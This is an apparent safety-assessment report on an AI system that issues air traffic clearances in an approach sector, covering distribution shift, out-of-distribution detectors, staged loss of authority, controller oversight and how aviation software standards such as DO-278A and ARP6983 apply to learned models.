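The training improved the model's performance on all three collections, but a panel that saw only the 10% figure would badly underestimate the errors on crews from elsewhere, for example after a foreign airline added flights. The measure also gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong "good morning". *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers in Singapore, reports the same trade-off between local and foreign speech. Accent is only part of the reason. *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?* (2022) also points to speaking speed, sound quality and vocabulary, all of which differ between airports.

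Flight paths vary by location too. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on landings at Zürich and used it to generate landing paths for Dublin. Its path error, which measures how far the shapes of generated paths differ from real ones, was 118, compared with 29 for a model trained on Dublin landings. After further training on 5% of the Dublin data, the error fell to 23. That 5% is no more than about 1,000 landings, or 28 hours of traffic in the reference sector, so some losses in performance can be repaired with little data.

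Even after training on all the Dublin data, paths from rarely used directions, such as the south-west, stayed the least accurate, though these are where a hazard analyst would most want improvement. In *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures* (2023), a model trained on New York's JFK airport similarly failed to reproduce some arrivals at Charlotte, including a flow from the north-west that followed no standard procedure. Both models generate typical traffic and don't predict where a particular aircraft will go, so an analyst can't convert their errors into a rate of wrong clearances.

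*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) has a useful test design for conflict resolution. The researchers trained an AI on the simplest of four traffic layouts, ran it on the other three without further training, and counted the aircraft that got through without a conflict. The closest before-and-after figures come from the drone study described under H3, but that was a deliberately hostile test of bad data, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast an AI would decline in ordinary service.

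### Writing down where the AI may work

The operating envelope is the written list of conditions in which the AI is approved to work. Software has to be able to check each condition, so "normal weather" is too vague. The limits below are assumptions, and some come from the worksheets for H1 and H3.

| Condition | Limit for ACT | Limit for APPROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Landing direction | West | West or east |
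| Arrivals | 36 an hour | 24 an hour |
| Thunderstorms | None within 30 nautical miles | None within 10 nautical miles |
| Aircraft | All carry TCAS | Any |
| Position sources | Radar and ADS-B agree | Radar works |
| Procedures | The version used in testing | The version used in testing |

The last row is an easy defence against concept drift, because formal procedures normally change on dates announced in advance. On each of those dates, the system would drop to ADVISE until engineers had tested the AI with the new procedure. The envelope cannot cover changes in controllers' informal habits, which happen without notice.

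A written envelope may not match the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked the training pictures for a model that finds the runway during landing. Only 64% of the pictures were within the written limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and the researchers removed the rest. An envelope may also permit a combination of conditions that the AI has hardly seen, such as eastward landings in cloud and heavy traffic, which is more dangerous. Developers should therefore count the training examples for each combination before the panel approves the limits.

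### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Dario and colleagues tested three detectors on 2,212 simulated pictures, about 20% of which the runway model got wrong. The envelope detector checked the aircraft's position and angle against the written limits. The picture detector compared each picture's features, such as brightness, with those of the training pictures. The model detector checked whether patterns inside the runway model differed from those it had shown when it was right.

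| Detector | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 23% | 20% |
| Picture | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The detectors caught mostly different errors, so combining them helps, but it also combines their false alarms. Together they still missed half the errors. In the reference system, rejecting 39% of good clearances would interrupt the controller about 70 times an hour. Dario and colleagues concluded that their detectors reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

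The picture detector's results also show that an unfamiliar input is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer. In heavy artificial fog, the detector flagged 96% of the wrong answers but also 94% of the right ones. With a medium level of frosted blur, it flagged 16% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones, so an alarm was a slight sign that the model was correct. These were simple tests on single pictures, and detectors designed for aircraft tracks might do better.

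In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) describe a way to detect when traffic no longer moves as it did in a prediction model's training data. A small added network takes the first half of a path that a vehicle has already travelled and forecasts the second half. Because the real second half is known, the detector can score the forecast at once, and a poor score suggests that traffic has changed. The original prediction model stays unchanged, so a safety case for it would need less rework. They found that the method substantially improved detection, but they tested it on road traffic, not aircraft.

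### One detector, three settings

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes ten errors in every 100,000 clearances. Suppose also that 1,000 of these clearances are for unfamiliar situations and include five of the errors, while the other 99,000 include the remaining five. Assume that the controller handles every flagged case correctly.

| Setting | Unfamiliar cases flagged | Familiar cases flagged | Flags an hour | Errors left per 100,000 clearances |
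|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 20% | 37 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 70% | 1% | 3 | 6.5 |
| Lax | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 9.5 |

The sensitive setting would stop the most errors, but it raises a flag every 97 seconds, and 95% of the flags are false. If the facility switches the detector off after a week, all ten errors return, while the worksheet still lists it as stopping more than half of them. The lax setting raises a flag only about every three hours, which bothers nobody, but it stops only one error in 20.

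The middle setting leaves more errors than the sensitive one was supposed to, but people might keep using it. The panel should score the detector at the setting the facility will use, and only authorised engineers should be able to change that setting. No setting does much to reduce the five errors in familiar situations, so the monitor from H1 is still necessary.

### Deadlines and a simpler fallback

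If each clearance has a deadline, software can detect when the AI is too slow. Suppose each clearance must be ready within five seconds of the radar measurement it is based on. The five seconds must be counted from the measurement, because a request may wait in a queue before the planner starts work. The software discards late clearances because the aircraft have moved. The designers should set a target for the slowest answers as well as the average, such as 999 in 1,000 clearances meeting the deadline. At 180 clearances an hour, one would then be late about every 5.6 hours.

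The aircraft still needs an instruction, and under the rule proposed for H2 it has 60 seconds of safe flight left. A simple rule-based program could issue one in that time. It might look roughly like Hawk, the rule-based agent in the NATS test. Carvell and colleagues explain that Hawk has one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening their routes, and a fallback needs only the first set.

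However, Hawk failed its safety assessment, so readable rules alone do not make a program safe. The fallback should have a smaller job than Hawk's, such as stopping descents at separate altitudes or sending aircraft to published holding patterns until the controller takes over. Seven aircraft spaced 1,000 feet apart vertically need a band 6,000 feet deep, and the designers would have to check that the sector has that much room. The fallback also needs its own computer, or the load that delayed the planner would delay it too.

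### Moving from ACT to APPROVE to ADVISE

When the signs of trouble grow, the system should give up authority in stages. Any one of these assumed triggers would be enough.

| Signal | From ACT to APPROVE | From APPROVE to ADVISE |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | A condition breaks the ACT limit | A condition breaks the APPROVE limit |
| Unfamiliar situations | More than 5 flags in 10 minutes | More than 10 flags in 10 minutes |
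| Missed deadlines | 3 in an hour | 6 in an hour |
| Blocked clearances | 24 in four weeks | 36 in four weeks |

The first three signals can change within minutes, but the last one takes weeks to assess. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the monitor would block an average of about three clearances a week. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one week in 12, so a weekly trigger at six would cause many false alarms. Over four weeks the average is 12, and chance would produce 24 or more less than once in 500 such periods. However, the longer window delays detection, and even if the error rate doubled, the count would reach 24 in only about half of all four-week periods. Engineers should also keep a separate count for each landing direction, because the update in the earlier example would have lowered the total.

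Each reduction in the AI's authority gives the controller more work, often just as the weather worsens, and the controller may not be able to take it on that quickly. Traffic should therefore be reduced first. At 24 arrivals an hour, a controller in APPROVE has 30 seconds for each clearance instead of 20. Aircraft already in the sector stay for about 12 minutes, so neighbouring sectors have to slow the flow well before a storm arrives.

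The decision to cut traffic may itself depend on an AI forecast. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) warns that changes in the data can make airport capacity forecasts inaccurate and lead to unsafe decisions about holding flights. It proposes considering a set range around the forecast and choosing the plan with the best worst-case result in that range. This helps if the change stays inside the range.

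If ADVISE mode is not cautious enough, for example because the AI keeps proposing altitudes from an old procedure, the display should hide the AI's proposals altogether. To avoid switching back and forth between modes, the system should return to a higher mode only after 30 minutes without further problems (an assumed figure) and with a supervisor's agreement. If blocked clearances caused the move to a lower mode, the system should stay there until engineers find out why they were blocked.

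### Frozen models and rollback

A frozen model does not learn while in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which covers aircraft and related systems, calls such a model "learned" AI and expects each new version to go through safety assurance. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, as a research topic, partly because such a system could adapt in ways that make it worse. The reference system should use frozen models for the same reason. Freezing prevents unplanned changes to the AI, but the traffic it handles will still change.

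Developers would have to retrain the model from time to time. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) found that retrained models predicted flight delays in Brazil better than models trained once, but that retraining too often could hurt accuracy as much as retraining too rarely. After a sudden change, there may be too little new data to retrain on, a problem practitioners reported during the COVID-19 pandemic.

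Every update needs retesting, with results reported for each landing direction and type of traffic as well as on average. The facility should keep the previous version installed so it can go back within minutes. But if a procedure has changed since that version was tested, going back introduces concept drift. Each stored version therefore needs its own envelope, and the software should block it from starting in ACT or APPROVE outside those limits.

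The FAA's manual allows temporary emergency modifications, including software patches, before a safety analysis. The FAA requires a memorandum within two days and the analysis within 30 days. A patched model could issue almost 130,000 clearances before the analysis is due. A sensible safety requirement would restrict any emergency version of the model to ADVISE until the analysis is complete.

### The completed worksheet for H4

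If the error rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the panel scores only the extra errors so that it doesn't count the H1 errors twice. At one near miss per 1,000 wrong clearances, as before, the extra errors add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ near misses per hour.

The monitor may be less independent here than in H1, since an outdated procedure can mislead both the monitor and the AI. If the monitor misses 10% of the extra errors for that reason, and the controller still misses one in ten, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ near misses per hour remain. Spotting the decline sooner would reduce the total number of near misses but not this hourly rate, because the FAA counts only the hours in which the hazard exists.

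| Column | Entry for H4 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, hazard | H4: the AI's errors become more frequent than the panel assumed, with no equipment fault |
| 3, causes | Changed traffic or procedures, conditions rare in training, computing load, an update that makes some cases worse |
| 4, system states | ACT, heavy traffic and cloud, with (a) airliners well above the ground or (b) aircraft without TCAS |
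| 5 and 6, controls, with justification | (a) TCAS, which does not depend on the AI's training; (b) none proven |
| 7, effects | Two aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart; a fatal mid-air collision |
| 8 and 9, severity, with rationale | Near miss: Major, because of the distance. Collision: Catastrophic, because people die |
| 10 and 11, likelihood, with rationale | Near miss: Probable, at an extra 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (assumed). Collision: needs a traffic model |
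| 12, initial risk | Near miss: 3B. Collision: high in (b), because the AI's error alone could cause it |
| 13, safety requirements | Written envelope, detector with a locked setting, five-second deadline, rule-based fallback, the triggers above, frozen models, rollback, emergency versions in ADVISE only, plus the H1 monitor and supervision. ATO plans to implement: yes (assumed) |
| 14, organisation responsible | The office that buys the system, with the facility's managers for the triggers |
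| 15, predicted residual risk | Near miss: 3C, at 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (assumed). Collision: depends on the traffic model in (a); avoided in ACT in (b) |
| 16, safety performance targets | Fewer than 24 blocked clearances in any four weeks, and 999 in 1,000 answers within five seconds |

If monitoring shows that the predicted residual risk is not being met, the FAA allows the official who accepted the risk to either call the panel back or accept the current risk as the new prediction. Repeated acceptance could let the AI get steadily worse, with an official approving each decline. The worksheet should therefore state an error rate, perhaps three in 10,000, at which the panel has to meet again.

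## Can a human controller catch the AI's errors and take over?

All four worksheets rely on the human controller. For H1 and H4, the panel assumes that a controller in ACT misses one wrong clearance in ten. For H2, it allows the controller 25 seconds to understand a failure and switch radios. For H3, it expects the controller to take over if the radar is doubtful.

Catching an error and taking over are different tasks, and a controller could be good at one and poor at the other. To catch an error, the controller has to notice one bad instruction among a great many good ones. Taking over requires the controller to start directing about seven aircraft that the AI has been directing.

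### Noticing what the automation missed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working without the software. The simulated airspace gave pilots more freedom to choose their routes than an approach sector does, so the result may not transfer exactly.

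In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control a simplified en route sector with a median of eight aircraft at a time. Each student worked three 30-minute sessions containing 30 conflicts. For half the students, the software resolved conflicts itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The software failed on six conflicts in both groups.

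Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with less automation. At 180 knots, an aircraft flies 0.6 nautical miles in that time. The extra automation mainly slowed students down, since the share of missed conflicts they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups.

Students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point, on a ten-point scale, that their workload rose above its usual level, and 1.4 times less likely for each extra point of fatigue. Rising trust in the software, however, made them 1.36 times more likely to resolve one, which does not fit the idea that trust makes people complacent. The experiment also did not reproduce the same group's earlier finding that linked rising trust to slower responses. Simply telling controllers to distrust the AI may therefore achieve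 little.

The software in that experiment failed every 15 minutes on average, which gave students a reason to keep looking. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), the automation missed only one conflict. Participants' trust grew as they waited, and they detected the failure better if their instructions had led them to expect low reliability at that moment. Automation reduced their workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better on their other tasks.

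Failures in the reference system would be far rarer. At the rates assumed for H1, about one clearance in 910,000 is wrong and gets past the monitor. Assuming a controller spends 1,000 hours a year at the position, they would encounter such an error about once every five years.

Professional controllers may cope better than students. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, studied 17 professionals in a busy en route simulation, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. The controllers worked for eight minutes with extra automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with malfunctioning automation. In the last phase, the software sometimes marked a conflict as handled when it had done nothing.

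The controllers' performance ratings, both from themselves and from expert observers, did not change significantly between phases. Only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came during the malfunctions. These results are encouraging, but the ratings covered overall performance, not missed conflicts. The controllers also directed traffic throughout, so they had little chance to become passive. The ethics approval dates from 2017, so the tools are probably much older than the paper.

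Short trials also show little about how controllers perform at the end of a shift. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review published in 2026, notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours. It describes lapses of attention in both quiet periods and sudden rushes, and slower responses when automation handles routine work.

### Following bad advice

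In ADVISE and APPROVE, the controller judges a specific proposal. The closest measurement of this judgement comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, in which participants chose between two manoeuvres after a program recommended one. They followed the advice in 75.3% of trials where it was correct and 56.6% of trials where it was wrong.

The participants therefore noticed some of the errors, but they were poor at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. They rejected 43% of the wrong recommendations and 25% of the correct ones. At 180 clearances an hour, a controller who behaved like them would turn down about 45 good ones. A more transparent version of the program did not help. Participants who used it followed wrong advice in 60.6% of trials, compared with 51.3% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

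The wrong manoeuvre in this experiment was only the worse of two options, and a controller might be quicker to reject an altitude that another aircraft is using. But controllers don't judge advice on safety alone. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli had 34 controllers resolve en route conflicts with help from an AI, and found that controllers' acceptance of the advice was affected by how closely it matched their own way of working. A controller might therefore refuse a safe clearance because it is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because it resembles what they would have done.

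Imperfect software can still be useful if the controller remains active. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) reports an FAA experiment in which eight controllers had a conflict predictor whose alerts were often unreliable. The predictor still improved their performance when it appeared on the main radar display, but they ignored it when it appeared only on a neighbouring display. They also found its many low-priority alerts distracting.

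### Taking over the sector

None of these experiments timed a controller taking over a full approach sector from an AI. The nearest evidence comes from the second phase of Borghini and colleagues' experiment. The controllers' performance did not drop significantly when the extra tools disappeared from their screens, but they already knew where their aircraft were going.

A planned handover is easier for the human controller to manage than a sudden failure. The German Aerospace Center has developed a digital controller that returns an aircraft to a human when the system reaches its limits. Diedrich (2026), in *Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen*, examines what order the handover steps should follow and how much warning the human can expect. In the reference system, the AI could hand over one flight at a time while directing the others, but if its computer fails, the controller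 has to take over all seven flights at once.

The 25 seconds allowed for H2 may be too short. If the controller needs five seconds per aircraft to take in its position, altitude, last clearance and what it must do next, seven aircraft would take 35 seconds. Even with the most urgent flights listed first, the controller cannot safely turn one aircraft without knowing where the others are.

The designers could raise the guaranteed period of safe flight from 60 to 70 seconds or reduce traffic. In 25 seconds, the controller could take in five aircraft. If each spends 12 minutes in the sector, that is 25 arrivals an hour. The operating envelope proposed under H4 allows 36 an hour in ACT, so on these assumptions ACT would admit more traffic than a person could take over.

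### What the controller can do in each mode

The miss rates below are cautious placeholders, because the experiments do not provide a rate for approach controllers. The 0.6 rate is rounded up from the 56.6% of wrong recommendations that participants followed.

| Mode | Time to judge a clearance | What the controller knows | Miss rate to assume for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISE | Up to 20 seconds in heavy traffic, less the time needed to speak | Every clearance, because the controller has spoken it and heard the reply | 0.6 |
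| APPROVE | Up to 20 seconds in heavy traffic | Every clearance, if the controller reads it before consenting | 0.6, or more if consent becomes a habit |
| ACT | 5 seconds before the AI speaks | Only the traffic the controller has chosen to follow | 1 for stopping a clearance in time |

Suppose a proper check takes eight seconds. In APPROVE, the controller would spend 40% of the time checking. In ADVISE, speaking the clearance and hearing the readback might add another eight seconds, leaving four seconds free out of every 20. ADVISE keeps the controller best informed, but it may be too much work at 36 arrivals an hour, and heavy workload made the students miss conflicts.

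In ACT, the AI would transmit three seconds before the controller finished the check. The controller could still correct the clearance by radio, often with a minute or two to spare. Because the five-second stop has a miss rate of 1, the panel should not count on the stop button, but it should measure these late corrections separately.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, describes a similar arrangement in its *Automation roadmap*. At level 4, the system works autonomously under human supervision and suggests returning to a lower level when it risks leaving its design limits. Someone still has to act on that suggestion, whereas the reference system moves to a lower level by itself, which is safer if the supervisor's attention has drifted.

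### Testing the one-in-ten assumption

The fault tree for H1 shows the effect of a higher miss rate. The table keeps the other assumptions, including that 1% of AI errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor.

| Share of wrong clearances the controller misses | Average interval between uncaught ones at one position | Near misses per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 years | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3D |
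| 5 in 10 | 14 months | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3D |
| 6 in 10 | 1 year | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3C |
| All | 7 months | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3C |

The experiments do not support the assumption that the controller misses only one in ten of the errors that get past the monitor, but the score changes only if the controller misses more than half. The monitor blocks almost 99% of the AI's errors, while even a controller who met the assumption would stop only 90% of the rest. For H4, the score stays at 3C even if the controller catches none of them.

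The H2 score depends more heavily on the controller. It assumes that the safety requirements prevent 95% of the near misses when one frequency fails. If they prevented less than about 91%, the score would rise from 3D to 3C. Most of those requirements work only if the controller can take over in time, so a panel that can fund only one set of human trials should probably use it to test takeover time.

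The fault tree also treats the controller and the monitor as independent, but a controller who knows that software has already checked a clearance may look at it less carefully. Bowden and colleagues similarly found that people were worse at detecting a failure when they expected high reliability. A miss rate measured without the monitor could underestimate how often controllers miss errors when they have one, so the trials should include the monitor.

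### Is a human monitor worth having?

Many people in aviation want a human to keep control. In *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says*, an aviation chief executive told Higgins (2025) that people should "never really give the full reins to a computer". The article's explanation, that AI cannot react quickly enough, is unconvincing because the assessor of the NATS agents described under H1 faulted their judgement, not their speed.

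A better argument is that controllers know things the AI doesn't. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses air traffic control as an example, lists missing information among the ways such AI can fail. In the earlier example, only the controllers on the telephone call knew about the climb they had agreed. The paper also warns that automating some tasks can disrupt how people coordinate.

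Critics accept that people can contribute a great deal, but doubt that they can do so by supervising automation. De Rooij's 2025 dissertation, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, opens with Hancock's remark that if a system rarely requires people to respond, "they will rarely respond when required." It lists sudden peaks in workload, loss of skill and boredom among the problems of supervising automation. In *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention*, Badea, de Rooij and colleagues call the supervisor's role "generally unsuitable for humans".

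The experiments fit both views fairly well. The FAA's eight controllers benefited from unreliable software while they directed traffic themselves. The students who had to find failures in software that resolved conflicts were slow to do so. The evidence supports keeping a controller at the position with real work to do, but it gives little support for counting someone who only watches as a safeguard that stops nine errors in ten.

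One alternative is to divide the flights between the human and the software. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst gave each full authority over its own flights in the same airspace. Six working en route controllers found this acceptable after some practice, though almost all changed which flights the software handled. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* describes software that assigns the more complex flights to the human. Two professional controllers tried it.

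This would keep the controller active, but it suits cruising traffic better than arrivals. In the reference sector, every aircraft joins the same line to the runway, so the controller's flights and the AI's would constantly affect one another. The controller and the AI would need to share every planned turn and descent with each other, or the telephone problem would return in another form.

### Displays that make errors easier to see

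The FAA's manual says that when investigators blame an accident or incident on human error, they often find problems with the display, workload or training. It calls for designs that tolerate such errors by making them obvious and leaving time to recover. FAA policy therefore gives the panel a reason to ask why a controller would miss a wrong clearance, as well as how often.

The display should show the AI's next planned action as well as the clearance it is about to send. A line ahead of each aircraft could mark the planned turn and its time, so the controller can see when a turn has been missed, which is otherwise very hard to notice. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) describes a European trial in Madrid in March 2025 that put a yellow circle around the flights an AI assistant was handling. Four controllers worked with the assistant in traffic that rose gradually, fell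 or came in sudden bursts.

The display should also warn when errors are more likely, for example when aircraft start landing towards the east, because Bowden and colleagues' participants did better when they expected trouble. Controllers should see the clearances that the monitor blocks, which would give them many more examples of the AI's mistakes than the few that get past the monitor.

### Traffic limits and staffing

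*Human machine collaboration in en route operations* explains that control centres already limit the traffic in each sector to what its controllers can handle. A facility with an AI that could handle 50 arrivals an hour would be tempted to raise the limit, but if the AI then failed, the controllers could not manage the traffic. The limit should be based on trials in which ordinary controllers take over at the end of a shift, not on the AI's capacity.

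If a facility used the AI to let one controller watch two sectors, a fault affecting both sectors could leave that controller handling 14 aircraft. The panel could require one controller per sector, and a second qualified controller who can reach the position within a minute (an assumed limit). During a failure, one could speak to the pilots while the other called neighbouring sectors.

Time at the position also needs a limit. A facility might change the controller in ACT every 30 minutes, although each new controller must learn the traffic. Fatigue data could help the facility decide when to make the change. Trampitsch-Vink explains in *Automate to illuminate* that Austro Control, which manages Austrian airspace, calculates fatigue and performance risks from live data and uses them to plan staffing and sectors. The reference system could lower its traffic limit when these risks are high.

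### Loss of skill

A controller who rarely directs traffic may get worse at it. A search in early December 2026 found no study that measured this in controllers working with AI, so how fast the skill fades is unknown. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) gives indirect evidence that the skill matters. It found that people who were better at judging conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed. Skill explained only part of the difference between people, so practice would not solve the whole problem.

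Controllers should therefore handle real traffic without the AI on every shift, at first in quiet periods and later in busy ones. Doing this for an hour a day would also show whether the facility can still run the sector by hand. New controllers might never learn to control traffic without the AI, so they should qualify on the sector without it before they supervise the AI.

Crews of controllers need a simulator to practise for rare emergencies, such as a sudden failure with seven aircraft on the screen. Controlling traffic manually in quiet periods would not prepare them for that.

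Badea and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from airport security, where software adds fake threats to luggage scans to keep screeners alert. The reference system could show the controller a deliberately wrong clearance that the software cannot transmit. At one every ten hours, each controller would see about 100 a year, compared with one real uncaught error every five years.

This would also test the one-in-ten assumption. If controllers missed one in ten errors, they would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so doing so would be good evidence that they miss fewer. The test would still overestimate how many errors they normally catch, because people who know that test errors are coming look harder. A controller dealing with a false error might also overlook a real one, so the tests should stop when traffic is heavy.

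## Do software assurance standards fit a learned model?

Because controllers may miss many of the AI's errors, the panel has to rely heavily on software such as the monitor. It needs evidence that the developers built that software properly. For ordinary programs, developers provide this evidence by following a development standard, which sets out how carefully to specify, write and test the code. RTCA, the standards body that analysed the in-trail procedure, publishes DO-278A for ground systems. The FAA prefers this standard for the air traffic software it buys.

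### How severity sets the level

DO-278A has six assurance levels, which mostly match the five levels for aircraft software.

| Ground level | Aircraft level | Worst effect usually matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A | Catastrophic |
| AL2 | B | Hazardous |
| AL3 | C | Major |
| AL4 | None | Between Major and Minor |
| AL5 | D | Minor |
| AL6 | E | No effect on safety |

To choose an assurance level, the office buying the system lists the system's functions and finds the worst credible effect of an error in each. It considers the harm to aircraft, not the extra work for controllers. In the reference system, the planner chooses altitudes, and a wrong one could cause a fatal collision, so the planner starts at AL1. A low error rate would not change this, because the level depends on severity. The FAA treats meeting the level as a safety requirement, so that requirement belongs in column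 13 of the worksheets, alongside the monitor.

At AL5, developers mainly show that the program meets its high-level requirements. At AL3 and stricter levels, they also trace each requirement through the detailed design to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements. Reviewers can then find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. At AL1 and AL2, people who did not write the code must do more of the checking.

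The top three levels also require developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the monitor should block a clearance if two aircraft will be less than 3 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". The faulty monitor would block a clearance that put two aircraft at the same altitude, even if they were 20 miles apart.

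| Level | What the tests must do | Smallest set of tests for this rule | Do they reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3 | Run every statement | 2 miles and 500 feet apart | No, the monitor blocks the clearance, as it should |
| AL2 | Also make every decision go both ways | Add 5 miles and 2,000 feet apart | No, the monitor allows it, as it should |
| AL1 | Also show that each condition can change the result by itself | 2 miles and 500 feet; 5 miles and 500 feet; 2 miles and 2,000 feet | Yes, the monitor wrongly blocks the last two |

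A lucky choice of tests could reveal the error at a lower level, but for this rule only AL1 guarantees it.

### No line of code to check

The planner should never clear a flight to an altitude that another aircraft is using. An engineer can point to the line of code in the monitor that enforces this requirement, but can't do the same for the planner. The planner is a trained network, which stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, often millions of them, and calculates its answer by multiplying and adding. No weight corresponds to the requirement. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA says that the links between requirements and design "are broken" for this reason.

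Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of it to some degree. Testing the planner on a single westward landing would therefore reach 100% coverage, even though the planner made mistakes when aircraft landed towards the east.

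DO-278A still works for the code around the network. The FAA's roadmap treats the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods, and the program that runs it as ordinary software. Conventional checks on that program could stop a technician from loading a model trained for another airport. They could also show whether the facility's computers produce slightly different outputs from the computers used in training, a problem that Bezzecchi and colleagues warn about.

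The FAA requires software that meets DO-278A to keep meeting it after every change, which is harder for a learned model than for conventional software. When a programmer changes one line of code, engineers can trace which requirements the change affects. Retraining can change every weight in the model, so engineers would have to assume that it affects every requirement.

The language model that words clearances raises a different problem if the developers buy it from another company. The FAA accepts an off-the-shelf product in a safety-critical system only if the design protects against any hazardous behaviour or the supplier fully specifies how the product behaves. No supplier could fully specify how a general-purpose language model behaves. The fixed phrases proposed under H1 would help protect against hazardous behaviour by preventing the model from changing an altitude.

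Developers can propose an alternative to DO-278A, but they have to compare the two and show that the alternative meets the same objectives. For a learned planner, the comparison would show gaps in tracing and coverage, and the developers would have to persuade the FAA that other evidence fills them.

### What the FAA has issued since 2024

The FAA's roadmap covers aircraft and related systems but excludes AI meant to make better use of airspace, so it is only a starting point for the reference system. The roadmap's seven principles include using existing safety rules where they work, focusing on safety, and adopting industry standards.

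Another principle is to treat AI as a computer, not a person. The FAA's reasons are that AI malfunctions differently from people and that its designers must remain responsible for it. This affects how a panel should interpret the NATS test described under H1, which used exercises written for trainee controllers. A trainee who passes will probably manage similar traffic, but an AI that passes might still fail in a situation a person would find easy.

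The roadmap also separates frozen models from those that keep learning, as described under H4. A model that keeps learning has no fixed version to check, so engineers would have to assure the learning process itself. In 2024, the FAA expected that to remain a research problem for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

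The last two principles are to proceed in small steps and to begin where the risk is low, for example with experimental aircraft and small drones. Airliners use an approach sector all day, so a system there cannot begin with only low-risk aircraft. The equivalent first steps would be shadow mode, then ADVISE during quiet hours.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early result of this approach. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the rules, and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", a document for one applicant's project. The tool is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to use its advice.

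General guidance has been slower. In the roadmap, the FAA promised a draft policy statement and a draft memo by the end of 2024, and papers on specific uses by March 2026. A search in early December 2026 found none of these documents. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September, but it omits drafts whose comment period has closed.

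The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) calls for new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which other software monitors the AI and intervenes if necessary. The report was published in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024. It does not set policy.

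### A joint standard that stops at AL3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe a draft that sets requirements for the model's performance, data and training. Developers must produce more evidence at stricter assurance levels.

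The first edition will not apply above AL3 and covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. A speech recogniser for readbacks could qualify, since people can transcribe the recordings, but a planner trained by reinforcement learning could not. The language model probably could not either, because developers usually train such models first to predict text and then often by reinforcement learning. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security, which matter for controller supervision and for H3.

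In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in early December 2026, with a target date of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due by the end of June 2027.

The AL3 limit may still permit a learned planner if it is paired with an independent monitor. ARP4754A, SAE's standard for developing whole systems, allows lower levels for some parts when two independent functions must both fail to cause a catastrophe. Developers can build one function to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. If the monitor met AL1, the planner might need only AL3, the highest level the new standard covers. Without the monitor, the planner would need AL1, and no published standard explains how a trained network could meet it.

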